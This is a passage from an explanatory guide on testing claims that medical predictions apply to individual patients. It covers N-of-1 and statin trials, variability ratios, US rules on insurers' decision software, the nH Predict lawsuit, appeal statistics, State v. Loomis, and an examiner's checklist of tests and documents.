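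Dawid and Senn also point out that where the method gives exact answers, a doctor could ask the patient what he would choose. In the example, 70% of men would survive if only those who wanted the drug got it. A doctor who doesn't know her patient's preference, and who counts a harm as three times as bad as a benefit is good, will withhold the drug, because it harms 21% of men and helps 49%, and three times 21% is more than 49%. If every doctor did this, 21% of men would survive, compared with 49% if all men got the drug.

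*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) replies that weighing harms this way is coherent, and that statisticians shouldn't dictate decision-makers' values. That fairly defends the doctor's consistency, but it doesn't change the number of deaths. For a tester, the dispute matters mainly when a vendor gives a single figure for the share of patients its product helps. That figure must rest on an assumption or on further data, and the tester should ask which.

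### Why one improvement does not make a responder

Even knowing the exact share of patients who benefit from a treatment would not identify them. Doctors often call a patient who improves on a drug a "responder", but the statistician Stephen Senn argues in *Statistical pitfalls of personalized medicine* (2018) that one improvement can't justify the label. In his example, 60% of people with a tension headache are pain-free two hours after taking paracetamol, compared with 50% after a placebo. The 60% might mean that the drug works for everyone in 60% of their headaches, or that it works for 60% of people every time.

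Treating a second headache in each person would distinguish the two cases. If everyone has a 60% chance of relief each time, 36% of people would be free of pain both times, 48% once and 16% neither time. If the treatment always works for 60% of people and never for the rest, 60% would be free of pain both times and 40% neither time. Looking for a gene that marks the responders makes sense only in the second case.

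Senn (2019) cites a review of 23 studies with 6,000 patients. After two hours, 59% of those who took paracetamol had at worst a mild headache, compared with 49% on placebo, and the reviewers concluded that "10% benefitted". But the same figures could arise if paracetamol helped every patient in one headache out of ten.

Senn also describes a trial that gave 71 patients two doses of the same drug. Twenty improved on both, 29 on neither and 14 only on the higher dose. The other eight improved on the lower dose but not on the higher one, which is hard to explain if response is a fixed trait. The same patient's response most likely varied from one occasion to the next.

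Repeating the drug isn't enough either, because a woman who recovers both times may have headaches that always pass within two hours. She needs at least two headaches with the drug and two without. The difference between one treated and one untreated occasion is made up of three parts:

difference = average effect + this patient's own departure from it + chance

With one pair of occasions per patient, nobody can tell whether a patient's gain differs from the average because of her own response to the treatment or because of chance. In a second pair, her own response is the same but chance is different. If the patients who gained most in the first pair also gain most in the second, patients really do respond differently. Suppose the measured gains have a standard deviation of 2 points in each pair and a correlation of 0.25 between pairs. The variance of patients' true gains is then 0.25 ×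 2² = 1, so their standard deviation is 1 point.

Few researchers collect such data. *Inter-Individual Heterogeneity in Aerobic Training Adaptations*, a review of how differently people respond to exercise, found only 15 studies that estimated measurement error or variation within a person.

### A trial with one patient

An N-of-1 trial is a randomized trial in which one patient supplies both the treated and the untreated outcomes. It suits a lasting, fairly stable condition and a treatment whose effect wears off.

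1. Fix the outcome and the smallest difference that would change the patient's decision.
2. Divide the trial into pairs of periods, one with the drug and one with a placebo, and let chance decide the order within each pair. Pairing stops slow changes, such as the seasons, from favouring either side.
3. Allow a washout, so that the drug from one period doesn't affect the scores in the next. The tester can leave a gap between periods or ignore the scores from the start of each one.
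4. Use identical tablets, so that neither the patient nor the doctor knows which is which.
5. Repeat the pair as often as the patient will tolerate.
6. Subtract within each pair, average the differences, and calculate the margin of error from how much they vary.

Here is an invented trial of a painkiller for a patient with chronic knee pain, scored from 0 to 10.

| Pair | Pain on the drug | Pain on placebo | Difference |
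|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 1 |

The average difference is 2 points, with a standard deviation of 1.4 and a standard error of 1.4/√4 = 0.7. With only four pairs, the 95% margin is 3.18 standard errors rather than the usual 1.96. That is about 2.3 points, so the interval runs from −0.3 to 4.3. The drug did better in all four pairs, but if it had no effect, this would still happen in one trial out of 16. With the same variation, the margin would be 3.5 points after three pairs and 1.2 after eight.

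A patient's own result can also be a worse guide than the group average. Suppose a large trial has found an average gain of 2 points, and true gains vary between patients with a standard deviation of only 0.3. The average is then typically off by about 0.3 points for any one patient, while the result from her own four pairs is off by about 0.7. In a real case that Dawid and Senn describe, researchers compared two formulations of a drug twice in each volunteer. They found no sign of personal differences, and the group average was a better estimate for each volunteer than the volunteer's own result.

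### Two trials of statin side effects

Many people stop taking statins, which lower cholesterol, because of symptoms such as aching muscles. Two British research teams used N-of-1 trials to test whether the statins were the cause.

*N-of-1 Trial of a Statin, Placebo, or No Treatment* (Wood, Howard and Finegold, 2020) reports the first results of SAMSON, a trial of 60 people who had given up statins because of symptoms that began within two weeks. Each received four bottles of a statin, four of identical placebo tablets and four empty bottles, one a month in random order. Participants scored their symptoms from 0 to 100 every day on a phone app, and 49 completed the year.

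| Months | Average symptom score (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| No tablets | 8.0 (4.7 to 11.3) |
| Placebo | 15.4 (12.1 to 18.7) |
| Statin | 16.3 (13.0 to 19.6) |

Placebo tablets raised the scores 90% as much as statin tablets did. Researchers call this a nocebo effect, meaning harm that comes from expecting harm. Without the months when no tablets were taken, nobody could tell this effect from aches that the patients would have had anyway.

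The team had planned to calculate this percentage for each participant. The average of the individual ratios was 2.2, with an interval from −62.3 to 66.7. Some people had almost the same symptoms with statins as without tablets, so the calculation divided by a number close to zero, and others felt better on statins. The 90% comes from pooling everyone's scores, so it is a group figure even though the data are from 60 single-patient trials.

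The individual records were still useful. Howard and colleagues (2021) published every participant's daily scores in *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial*. One person had almost no symptoms all year, another had intense symptoms whether or not they were taking tablets, and a third felt similarly bad on statins and placebo. Symptoms also fell quickly after people stopped taking either the statin or the placebo, so relief after stopping a statin doesn't show that the statin caused the symptoms. Six months after the trial, 30 of the 60 participants were taking statins again.

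*Statin treatment and muscle symptoms* (Herrett, Williamson and colleagues, 2021) reports the second trial, StatinWISE, which recruited 200 people who had stopped statins or were considering stopping because of muscle symptoms. Each had three two-month periods on a statin and three on placebo. The first two periods always included one of each, and nobody got the same treatment three times in a row. Participants scored their symptoms from 0 to 10 only in the last seven days of each period, to exclude effects from the previous period. Among the 151 with scores for both treatments, the average score was 0.11 points lower on statins, with a confidence interval from 0.36 lower to 0.14 higher.

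At the end, 113 people discussed their results. The 17 whose average symptom score was at least one point higher on statins learned that the drug might be contributing to their symptoms. With only three periods on statins and three on placebo, some gaps of that size will arise by chance, so 17 is not a count of the people harmed by statins. A tester would want to know how many people were at least one point worse on placebo.

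The averages in both trials do not rule out that a few people really are sensitive to statins. Also, 86 of the 200 participants in StatinWISE did not finish, although withdrawals were about as common on placebo as on the drug.

### Comparing the spread of outcomes

Researchers have also looked for personal responses in ordinary trials by comparing how much outcomes vary in the treated and untreated groups. If a drug helps some people greatly and others not at all, one might expect outcomes to vary more in the treated group. The variability ratio is the treated group's standard deviation divided by the comparison group's, so a ratio of 1 means equal spread.

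*Individual response to antidepressants for depression in adults* found no evidence that the spread of outcomes differed between the drug and placebo groups in 222 trials. *Does evidence support the high expectations placed in precision medicine?*, a review of trials of many treatments, found that in most of them the spread hardly changed or fell. It suggests there may be less scope for personalized treatment than people commonly assume.

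If a drug had the same effect on everyone, outcomes would be equally spread in the treated and untreated groups, but equal spread doesn't prove that the effect was the same. Suppose half of the patients would have a symptom score of 10 without the drug and half a score of 20. The drug raises the first half to 18 and lowers the second half to 8. The spread is the same as before and the average has improved by 2 points, but half of the patients are much worse. If the standard deviation of scores is 10 in both groups, the standard deviation of the individual effects could be anywhere from 0 to 20. Fan and Park explain that these extremes occur when patients' two potential outcomes are perfectly linked, in the same order for 0 and in the opposite order for 20.

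According to *Understanding variability*, McCutcheon and colleagues combined antipsychotic trials with 17,202 patients and found that response varied less on the drugs than on placebo. They later reanalysed the same patients and found that it varied more. In the first analysis, they had assumed that people who improve more on placebo also gain more from the drug, but the detailed data showed the opposite. If a drug helps most where placebo helps least, it brings patients' outcomes closer together, so the spread of outcomes understates how much the drug's effects differ between patients.

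With few trials, a difference in spread can also be hard to detect. *Heterogeneity and efficacy of antipsychotic treatment for schizophrenia* compared clozapine with other antipsychotics. The ratio was 0.98 (interval 0.90 to 1.06) in 11 studies of patients whose illness was not resistant to treatment, and 1.84 (interval 0.85 to 4.02) in four studies of resistant patients. The paper interprets both results as equal spread, but the second is also compatible with clozapine doubling the spread.

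For yes-or-no outcomes, comparing the spread of results in the treated and untreated groups adds nothing, because each group's recovery rate already determines its spread. If 60% of patients recover with a treatment and 50% recover without it, the comparison can't show whether the treatment harmed nobody or 40% of patients.

### Where nobody can repeat the treatment

An N-of-1 trial requires the patient to return to roughly the state she was in before treatment. This is impossible if the outcome is death or the treatment cures her. Surgery has lasting effects, so an N-of-1 trial could not have tested Angelina Jolie's preventive operation.

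The rehabilitation centre's extra physiotherapy is also unsuitable, because the patient is recovering anyway and her need for care on day 14 can be measured only once. Besides, she keeps the strength she gains in a treated week, which makes the untreated week after it look better than it should.

Stopping a drug can also be dangerous. *Response heterogeneity*, a review of psychiatry and chronic pain, warns that repeated trials within one patient can be prohibitively difficult or unethical. For degenerative or fatal conditions, Senn suggests measuring each patient repeatedly and modelling the results carefully. If that is also impossible, a tester can still use the sorted-groups test, which checks predicted benefits for groups of patients.

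When an outcome such as stroke can't be measured repeatedly in one patient, a related outcome such as blood pressure sometimes can. *The Precision HYpertenSIon Care (PHYSIC) study* gave each patient four blood-pressure drugs, one at a time, and then repeated two of them. Such a trial can show whether one drug consistently lowers a patient's blood pressure more than another, but not whether that drug will prevent her from having a stroke.

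## Checking compliance with rules that demand an individual decision

The law now requires some American health insurers to base their decisions on the individual patient. An insurer that uses software to help decide whether to pay for care may have to show an examiner, usually from a state insurance department or a federal agency, that the decision was based on the patient's own case. Small differences in the rules' wording determine which tests matter.

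### What the rules require

Judith Sullivan had a Medicare Advantage plan, in which a private insurer provides the benefits of Medicare, the federal health program for older people. Since January 2024, the federal regulation on these plans (42 CFR 422.101(c)) has required insurers to judge medical necessity from the patient's medical history, physician's recommendations and clinical notes, among other things. In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency that runs the program, explained that insurers may use software to assist a decision, but that software does not comply if it decides from a larger data set instead of the patient's own history, recommendations and notes. In the agency's example, an insurer can't stop paying for a patient's nursing home stay based only on a forecast of its length, and has to reassess the patient first.

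That example raises the separate questions of whether Sullivan needs care in a skilled nursing facility today and when she will stop needing it. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) explains that Medicare covers a stay if the patient needs daily skilled nursing or rehabilitation that, as a practical matter, only such a facility can provide. A nurse can answer the first question by examining Sullivan, without using a reference class, but the second requires a forecast.

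California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers software that health insurers use to judge medical necessity. The software must use the patient's medical history, the individual circumstances that her doctor presents and other relevant information in her record. It must not base its determination "solely on a group dataset". Only a physician or another competent health professional may deny, delay or change care based on medical necessity, and state regulators may inspect the software.

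The Alabama Legislature's *SB63* (2026) took effect on October 1, 2026. Its list of facts resembles California's, and a health professional must make every denial. Each year, an insurer must also certify to the state's Department of Insurance that its AI "does not rely on a group dataset to make determinations". This wording omits "solely", so it rules out any reliance on a group dataset. Washington and Colorado also passed laws in 2026, and an examiner there should first check for qualifiers such as "solely".

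State laws like these mostly don't reach plans like Sullivan's, because federal Medicare law overrides them.

### Which of the three claims the wording supports

Taken literally, California's ban on deciding "solely on a group dataset" excludes very little. Of the four rehabilitation models, it excludes only the constant model, which gives everyone 40%. It allows the age-group model, which also uses a fact about the patient, and it would allow a tool that used the four facts listed in the complaint about nH Predict. The list of required facts excludes more, including the age-group model, which doesn't use the patient's medical history.

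A seller can satisfy the list by adding one personal detail. An examiner would reject the decoy's birthdays as not clinical, so suppose the seller makes a new decoy that uses blood group O where the old one used odd birthdays. Half of the patients in each age group have blood group O, which is unrelated to complications and recovery in this invented population. The new decoy's forecasts are exactly as bad as before, even though they now depend on a clinical fact from the patient's own record.

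| Model | Uses more than group data | Responds to a clinical fact | More accurate than the age-group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | No | No | No |
| Age-group | Yes | No | No (it is the average) |
| Detailed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blood-group decoy | Yes | Yes | No |

An examiner in California could object that blood group isn't "relevant". Only outcomes can settle that, so the middle claim's basis in the law is this one word. The matching item in Alabama's list covers additional clinical information in the patient's record and doesn't mention relevance. Both states require insurers to review their tools periodically for accuracy, but neither sets a baseline the tools must beat. The texts therefore support the weak claim, with a list of facts attached, and only faintly support the middle one.

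Nothing in these rules requires the correct number for each patient, and no insurer could demonstrate from outcome data that it had met such a requirement.

Alabama's wording has the opposite problem. Read strictly, it would also exclude the detailed model, because that model's 80% is the rate among earlier patients, and any model trained on other people's records relies on a group dataset. An invented rule, such as sending home every patient who can walk 50 metres, would pass this part of the certification however often it was wrong. I doubt that the legislators intended this. They more likely meant that a group average must not replace the patient's file, which is close to California's rule. The law doesn't define "group dataset", but it defines a "group plan" as one that an employer or other body sponsors for its members, so an insurer could argue that "group dataset" means data about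 such a group. The Department has to adopt rules to enforce the law and could define the term in them.

Alabama's rules have other gaps. They define AI as covering only systems that can improve from experience without significant human oversight, so an insurer might argue that a frozen model falls outside the definition. The duties concern requests for prior authorization, meaning the insurer's approval of a service, and may not cover a decision to end a stay already under way. Most importantly, an insurer meets the requirements with a signed attestation, which may rest on "reasonable reliance" on its own policies and vendors. The signature shows only that somebody had grounds to trust the vendor, so the examiner should ask to see those grounds.

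The penalties are modest. After a hearing, the Department can impose a plan to correct the insurer's procedures. For repeat violations that amount to a general business practice, it can also fine the insurer up to $5,000 or suspend or revoke its authority to operate.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

*Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* is the best-known case about such a tool, but it will probably not resolve whether nH Predict judges individuals. Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. According to Potter, UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and Lokken's family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other patients sued in November 2023.

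In the *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), a joint filing on how the case should proceed, the plaintiffs allege that the company based its decisions on other patients' past data, and that its nurses and physicians had to follow the tool. The company replies that physicians, not AI, made the decisions.

In its 2026 court memorandum, UnitedHealth describes nH Predict as a care-planning tool that estimates, among other things, where "similarly situated members" went after discharge. It does not defend this forecast as individual, although its subsidiary naviHealth had called the tool's purpose "personalized" planning. The company says care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, can approve care but not deny it. It says only physicians deny care, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the tool.

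Even if all of that is true, the tool could still affect who loses coverage without its forecast appearing in any denial letter. Coordinators use it to help schedule reviews of whether a patient still qualifies, although the company says they set the schedule by their own judgment. Suppose each review carries a 10% chance of a mistaken denial. A patient whose short forecast leads to three reviews has a 27% chance of at least one mistake, compared with 10% for a patient who has one review.

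In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The other two concern the contract and depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The company could therefore win even if nH Predict gave every patient the same number of days, as long as physicians really decided, and it could lose even if every forecast was correct.

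The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued in March, reflects that focus. Besides documents on how the tool works, UnitedHealth must hand over the names of its developers, its AI Review Board's work on the tool, and records on the performance, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors. Most of this material goes back to 2017, so the plaintiffs can compare the company's practice before and after it adopted the tool in July 2019. The order cites a Senate investigation that found the company's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The rise is a good reason to investigate, but it isn't enough to determine how much the forecasts contributed, because naviHealth took over the reviews at the same time as the tool arrived.

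No court has yet ruled on the remaining claims, and the case was still in preparation in the autumn of 2026. The plaintiffs want damages for overpaid premiums, arguing that a plan is worth less if software replaces physicians. In August, the company asked to add a "filed-rate" defence, which generally bars lawsuits over prices that a regulator has accepted. The plaintiffs argued in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) that the company had known about their overpayment theory for years and asked too late. The magistrate judge, Shannon Elkins, let the company add the defence on September 1.

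The timetable, including the December 2027 trial date, is less certain than it looked in the spring. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, had given the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026, to ask the court for permission to sue on behalf of all affected customers. At the September hearing, Elkins postponed a deadline for the plaintiffs' experts to October 14 and told both sides to propose new dates for the remaining deadlines. Georgetown Law's docket lists another scheduling order on September 18, so the trial date may have moved too.

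### Why successful appeals reveal little about all denials

The plaintiffs' two best-known figures describe different patients. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* takes the 0.2% appeal rate from a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, not Medicare Advantage plans. It gives the reversal rate of over 90% "upon information and belief", meaning the plaintiffs believe it but have not yet proved it. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies the claim and adds that the figure appears to describe the whole market.

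Potter gives better figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole, though they cover prior authorization and not decisions to end a stay. In 2023, insurers denied 3.2 million requests. Patients appealed about 12% of those denials, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. Out of every 100 denials, then, about 10 were overturned on appeal and about 88 were never checked. The share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from about 10%, if all 88 were correct, to about 98%, if none were.

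The answer depends on who appeals. Here are two invented sets of 1,000 denials with the same appeal rate and the same success rate.

| | Patients appeal at random | Patients with good cases appeal more |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials | 800 | 200 |
| Appeals against wrong denials | 96 (12% of them) | 96 (48% of them) |
| Appeals against correct denials | 24 (12% of them) | 24 (3% of them) |
| Appeals that succeed | 80% | 80% |

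An examiner who sees only the appeals can't tell these columns apart. Even a successful appeal doesn't always mean the insurer misjudged the original file, because the patient's doctor may have sent new documents with the appeal.

The examiner can remedy this at little expense by drawing a random sample of denials that nobody appealed. A clinician who doesn't know the result then reviews each file as it stood on the day of the decision. With 200 files, the margin of error for the share of wrong denials is at most 7 percentage points, far narrower than the range from 10% to 98%. A high success rate on appeal is a good reason to draw this sample, but not a substitute for it.

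### Group scores in sentencing

Wisconsin's highest court considered a similar problem in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included high-risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. Loomis argued that a score built from group data violated his right to an individual sentence. He also objected that he could not check the score because the company treated its method as a trade secret.

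The court allowed judges to consider the score, though it accepted that COMPAS can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual. The score can't be the determinative factor, and the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. She may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The court also required written warnings with the scores, including that the company keeps its weighting secret, that the program compares defendants with a national sample that nobody had yet checked against Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had questioned how it classifies minority offenders.

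The court thus relied on the judge, not the program, to make the decision individual. Medicare's rules for insurers and California's "solely" rule similarly divide the work between people and programs. The Wisconsin warnings are more candid than most sales material, but a judge can't learn from them how accurate the score is or how much weight it deserves.

They also don't show whether the score decided the case. A judge or an insurer's physician who has seen a score can always write down other reasons afterwards, and those reasons don't show what she would have decided without it. An examiner can test this by taking 400 files in which the insurer has to decide on further care and randomly choosing half of them to include the forecast when physicians review them. Suppose the physicians deny care in 50% of the files with the forecast and 30% of the files without it. The difference is 20 points,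 give or take about 9, so the forecast influenced the decisions. Equal denial rates wouldn't prove that the forecast had no influence, because it could cause denials for some patients and approvals for others. The examiner should therefore also compare denial rates with and without the forecast separately for patients with short forecasts and patients with long ones.

### The examiner's file

The examiner should ask the insurer for these documents before running any test:

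1. The claim in writing, with the facts used, the population, the outcome and the time span.
2. A list of every field the tool receives, and a sample of complete patient files as they stood on the day of the forecast.
3. The tool's version history, including the date on which the developer froze the version under examination.
4. Forecasts and outcomes for patients admitted after that date, with the outcomes judged by someone who hadn't seen the forecasts.
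5. Instructions, targets and disciplinary rules for the staff who use the tool.
6. For each denial, the dates of the forecast, the reviews and the decision, the reviewer's notes, and the result of any appeal.
7. Whatever the person who signed the certification relied on, including the vendor's own test reports.

She also needs permission to run the tool. The plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth case will receive much of what items 5 and 6 cover, but not the source code or the medical guidelines behind the tool. A state regulator with the power to inspect software is in a better position.

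The tests run from the cheapest to the most demanding.

| Test | Section that explains it | Result that counts against the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the patient's file with the tool's inputs | "Choosing which facts about a person count" | The tool never receives a kind of fact that the rule lists |
| Edit clinical facts one at a time and together, and swap them between patients | "Testing whether the output changes with the person's details" | The output moves no more than it does between repeated runs |
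| Score the tool against the group average, and on shuffled files | "Testing whether the details make the judgment more accurate than a group average" | Its error is no lower than the average's, or shuffling doesn't raise it |
| Compare forecasts with outcomes in groups chosen beforehand | "Checking calibration within subgroups" | The gap exceeds the tolerance with 95% confidence |
| Withhold the forecast from half of the reviews | This section | Decisions follow the forecast when reviewers can see it |
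| Review a random sample of denials that nobody appealed | This section | Many of the denials were wrong |

A tool meant to predict who will benefit from a treatment needs the checks in "Testing a claim that some patients will benefit more than others" instead of the ordinary accuracy test.

A tool should fail under all of these rules if its output stays the same when the examiner changes the patient's clinical facts, including drastic ones such as a severe stroke, because it has not used her history or circumstances. The age-group model fails this test. An insurer can still comply if its physicians examine the whole file and decide for themselves, but it can't cite the tool as evidence that they did.

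A tool that responds to clinical facts without becoming more accurate is harder to deal with. The blood-group decoy should fail, and in California the word "relevant" gives the examiner a basis for failing it. Elsewhere she may have to report the result without calling it a violation. Both states' laws also prohibit discrimination, and poor accuracy in a subgroup can breach those rules.

### A specimen finding

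Suppose an examiner tests the detailed model on 1,000 later patients and finds the same rates as in the original example. Her finding could read as follows.

The examiner tested the frozen model on 1,000 patients whom this centre admitted after the developer had finished building it. The model receives only each patient's age group and whether she had a complication after surgery. It receives nothing about wounds, mobility or help at home, although the centre's files contain some of this information. Removing the complication from a file lowered the forecast by 40 percentage points for older patients and 20 for younger ones. The model's average squared error was 0.175, compared with 0.200 for a forecast from age group alone, a difference of 0.025 (95% interval 0.016 to 0.034). The model gave 250 older patients with a complication an 80% chance of still needing care on day 14, and 200 of them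 did need it. For patients like these at this centre, using the complication made the forecasts more accurate than the age-group average. The test does not establish that 80% was the chance for any one of the 250, or that the forecasts would be as accurate at another centre. The examiner did not test whether staff followed the forecasts when they decided on care.

For the blood-group decoy, the second paragraph would change.

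Changing the blood group in a file moved the forecast by 40 or 20 percentage points, but removing the complication did not change it. The model's average squared error was 0.225, which is 0.025 higher (95% interval 0.016 to 0.034) than the 0.200 for a forecast from age group alone. The model responds to a personal detail, but in this test its forecasts were less accurate than the group average.
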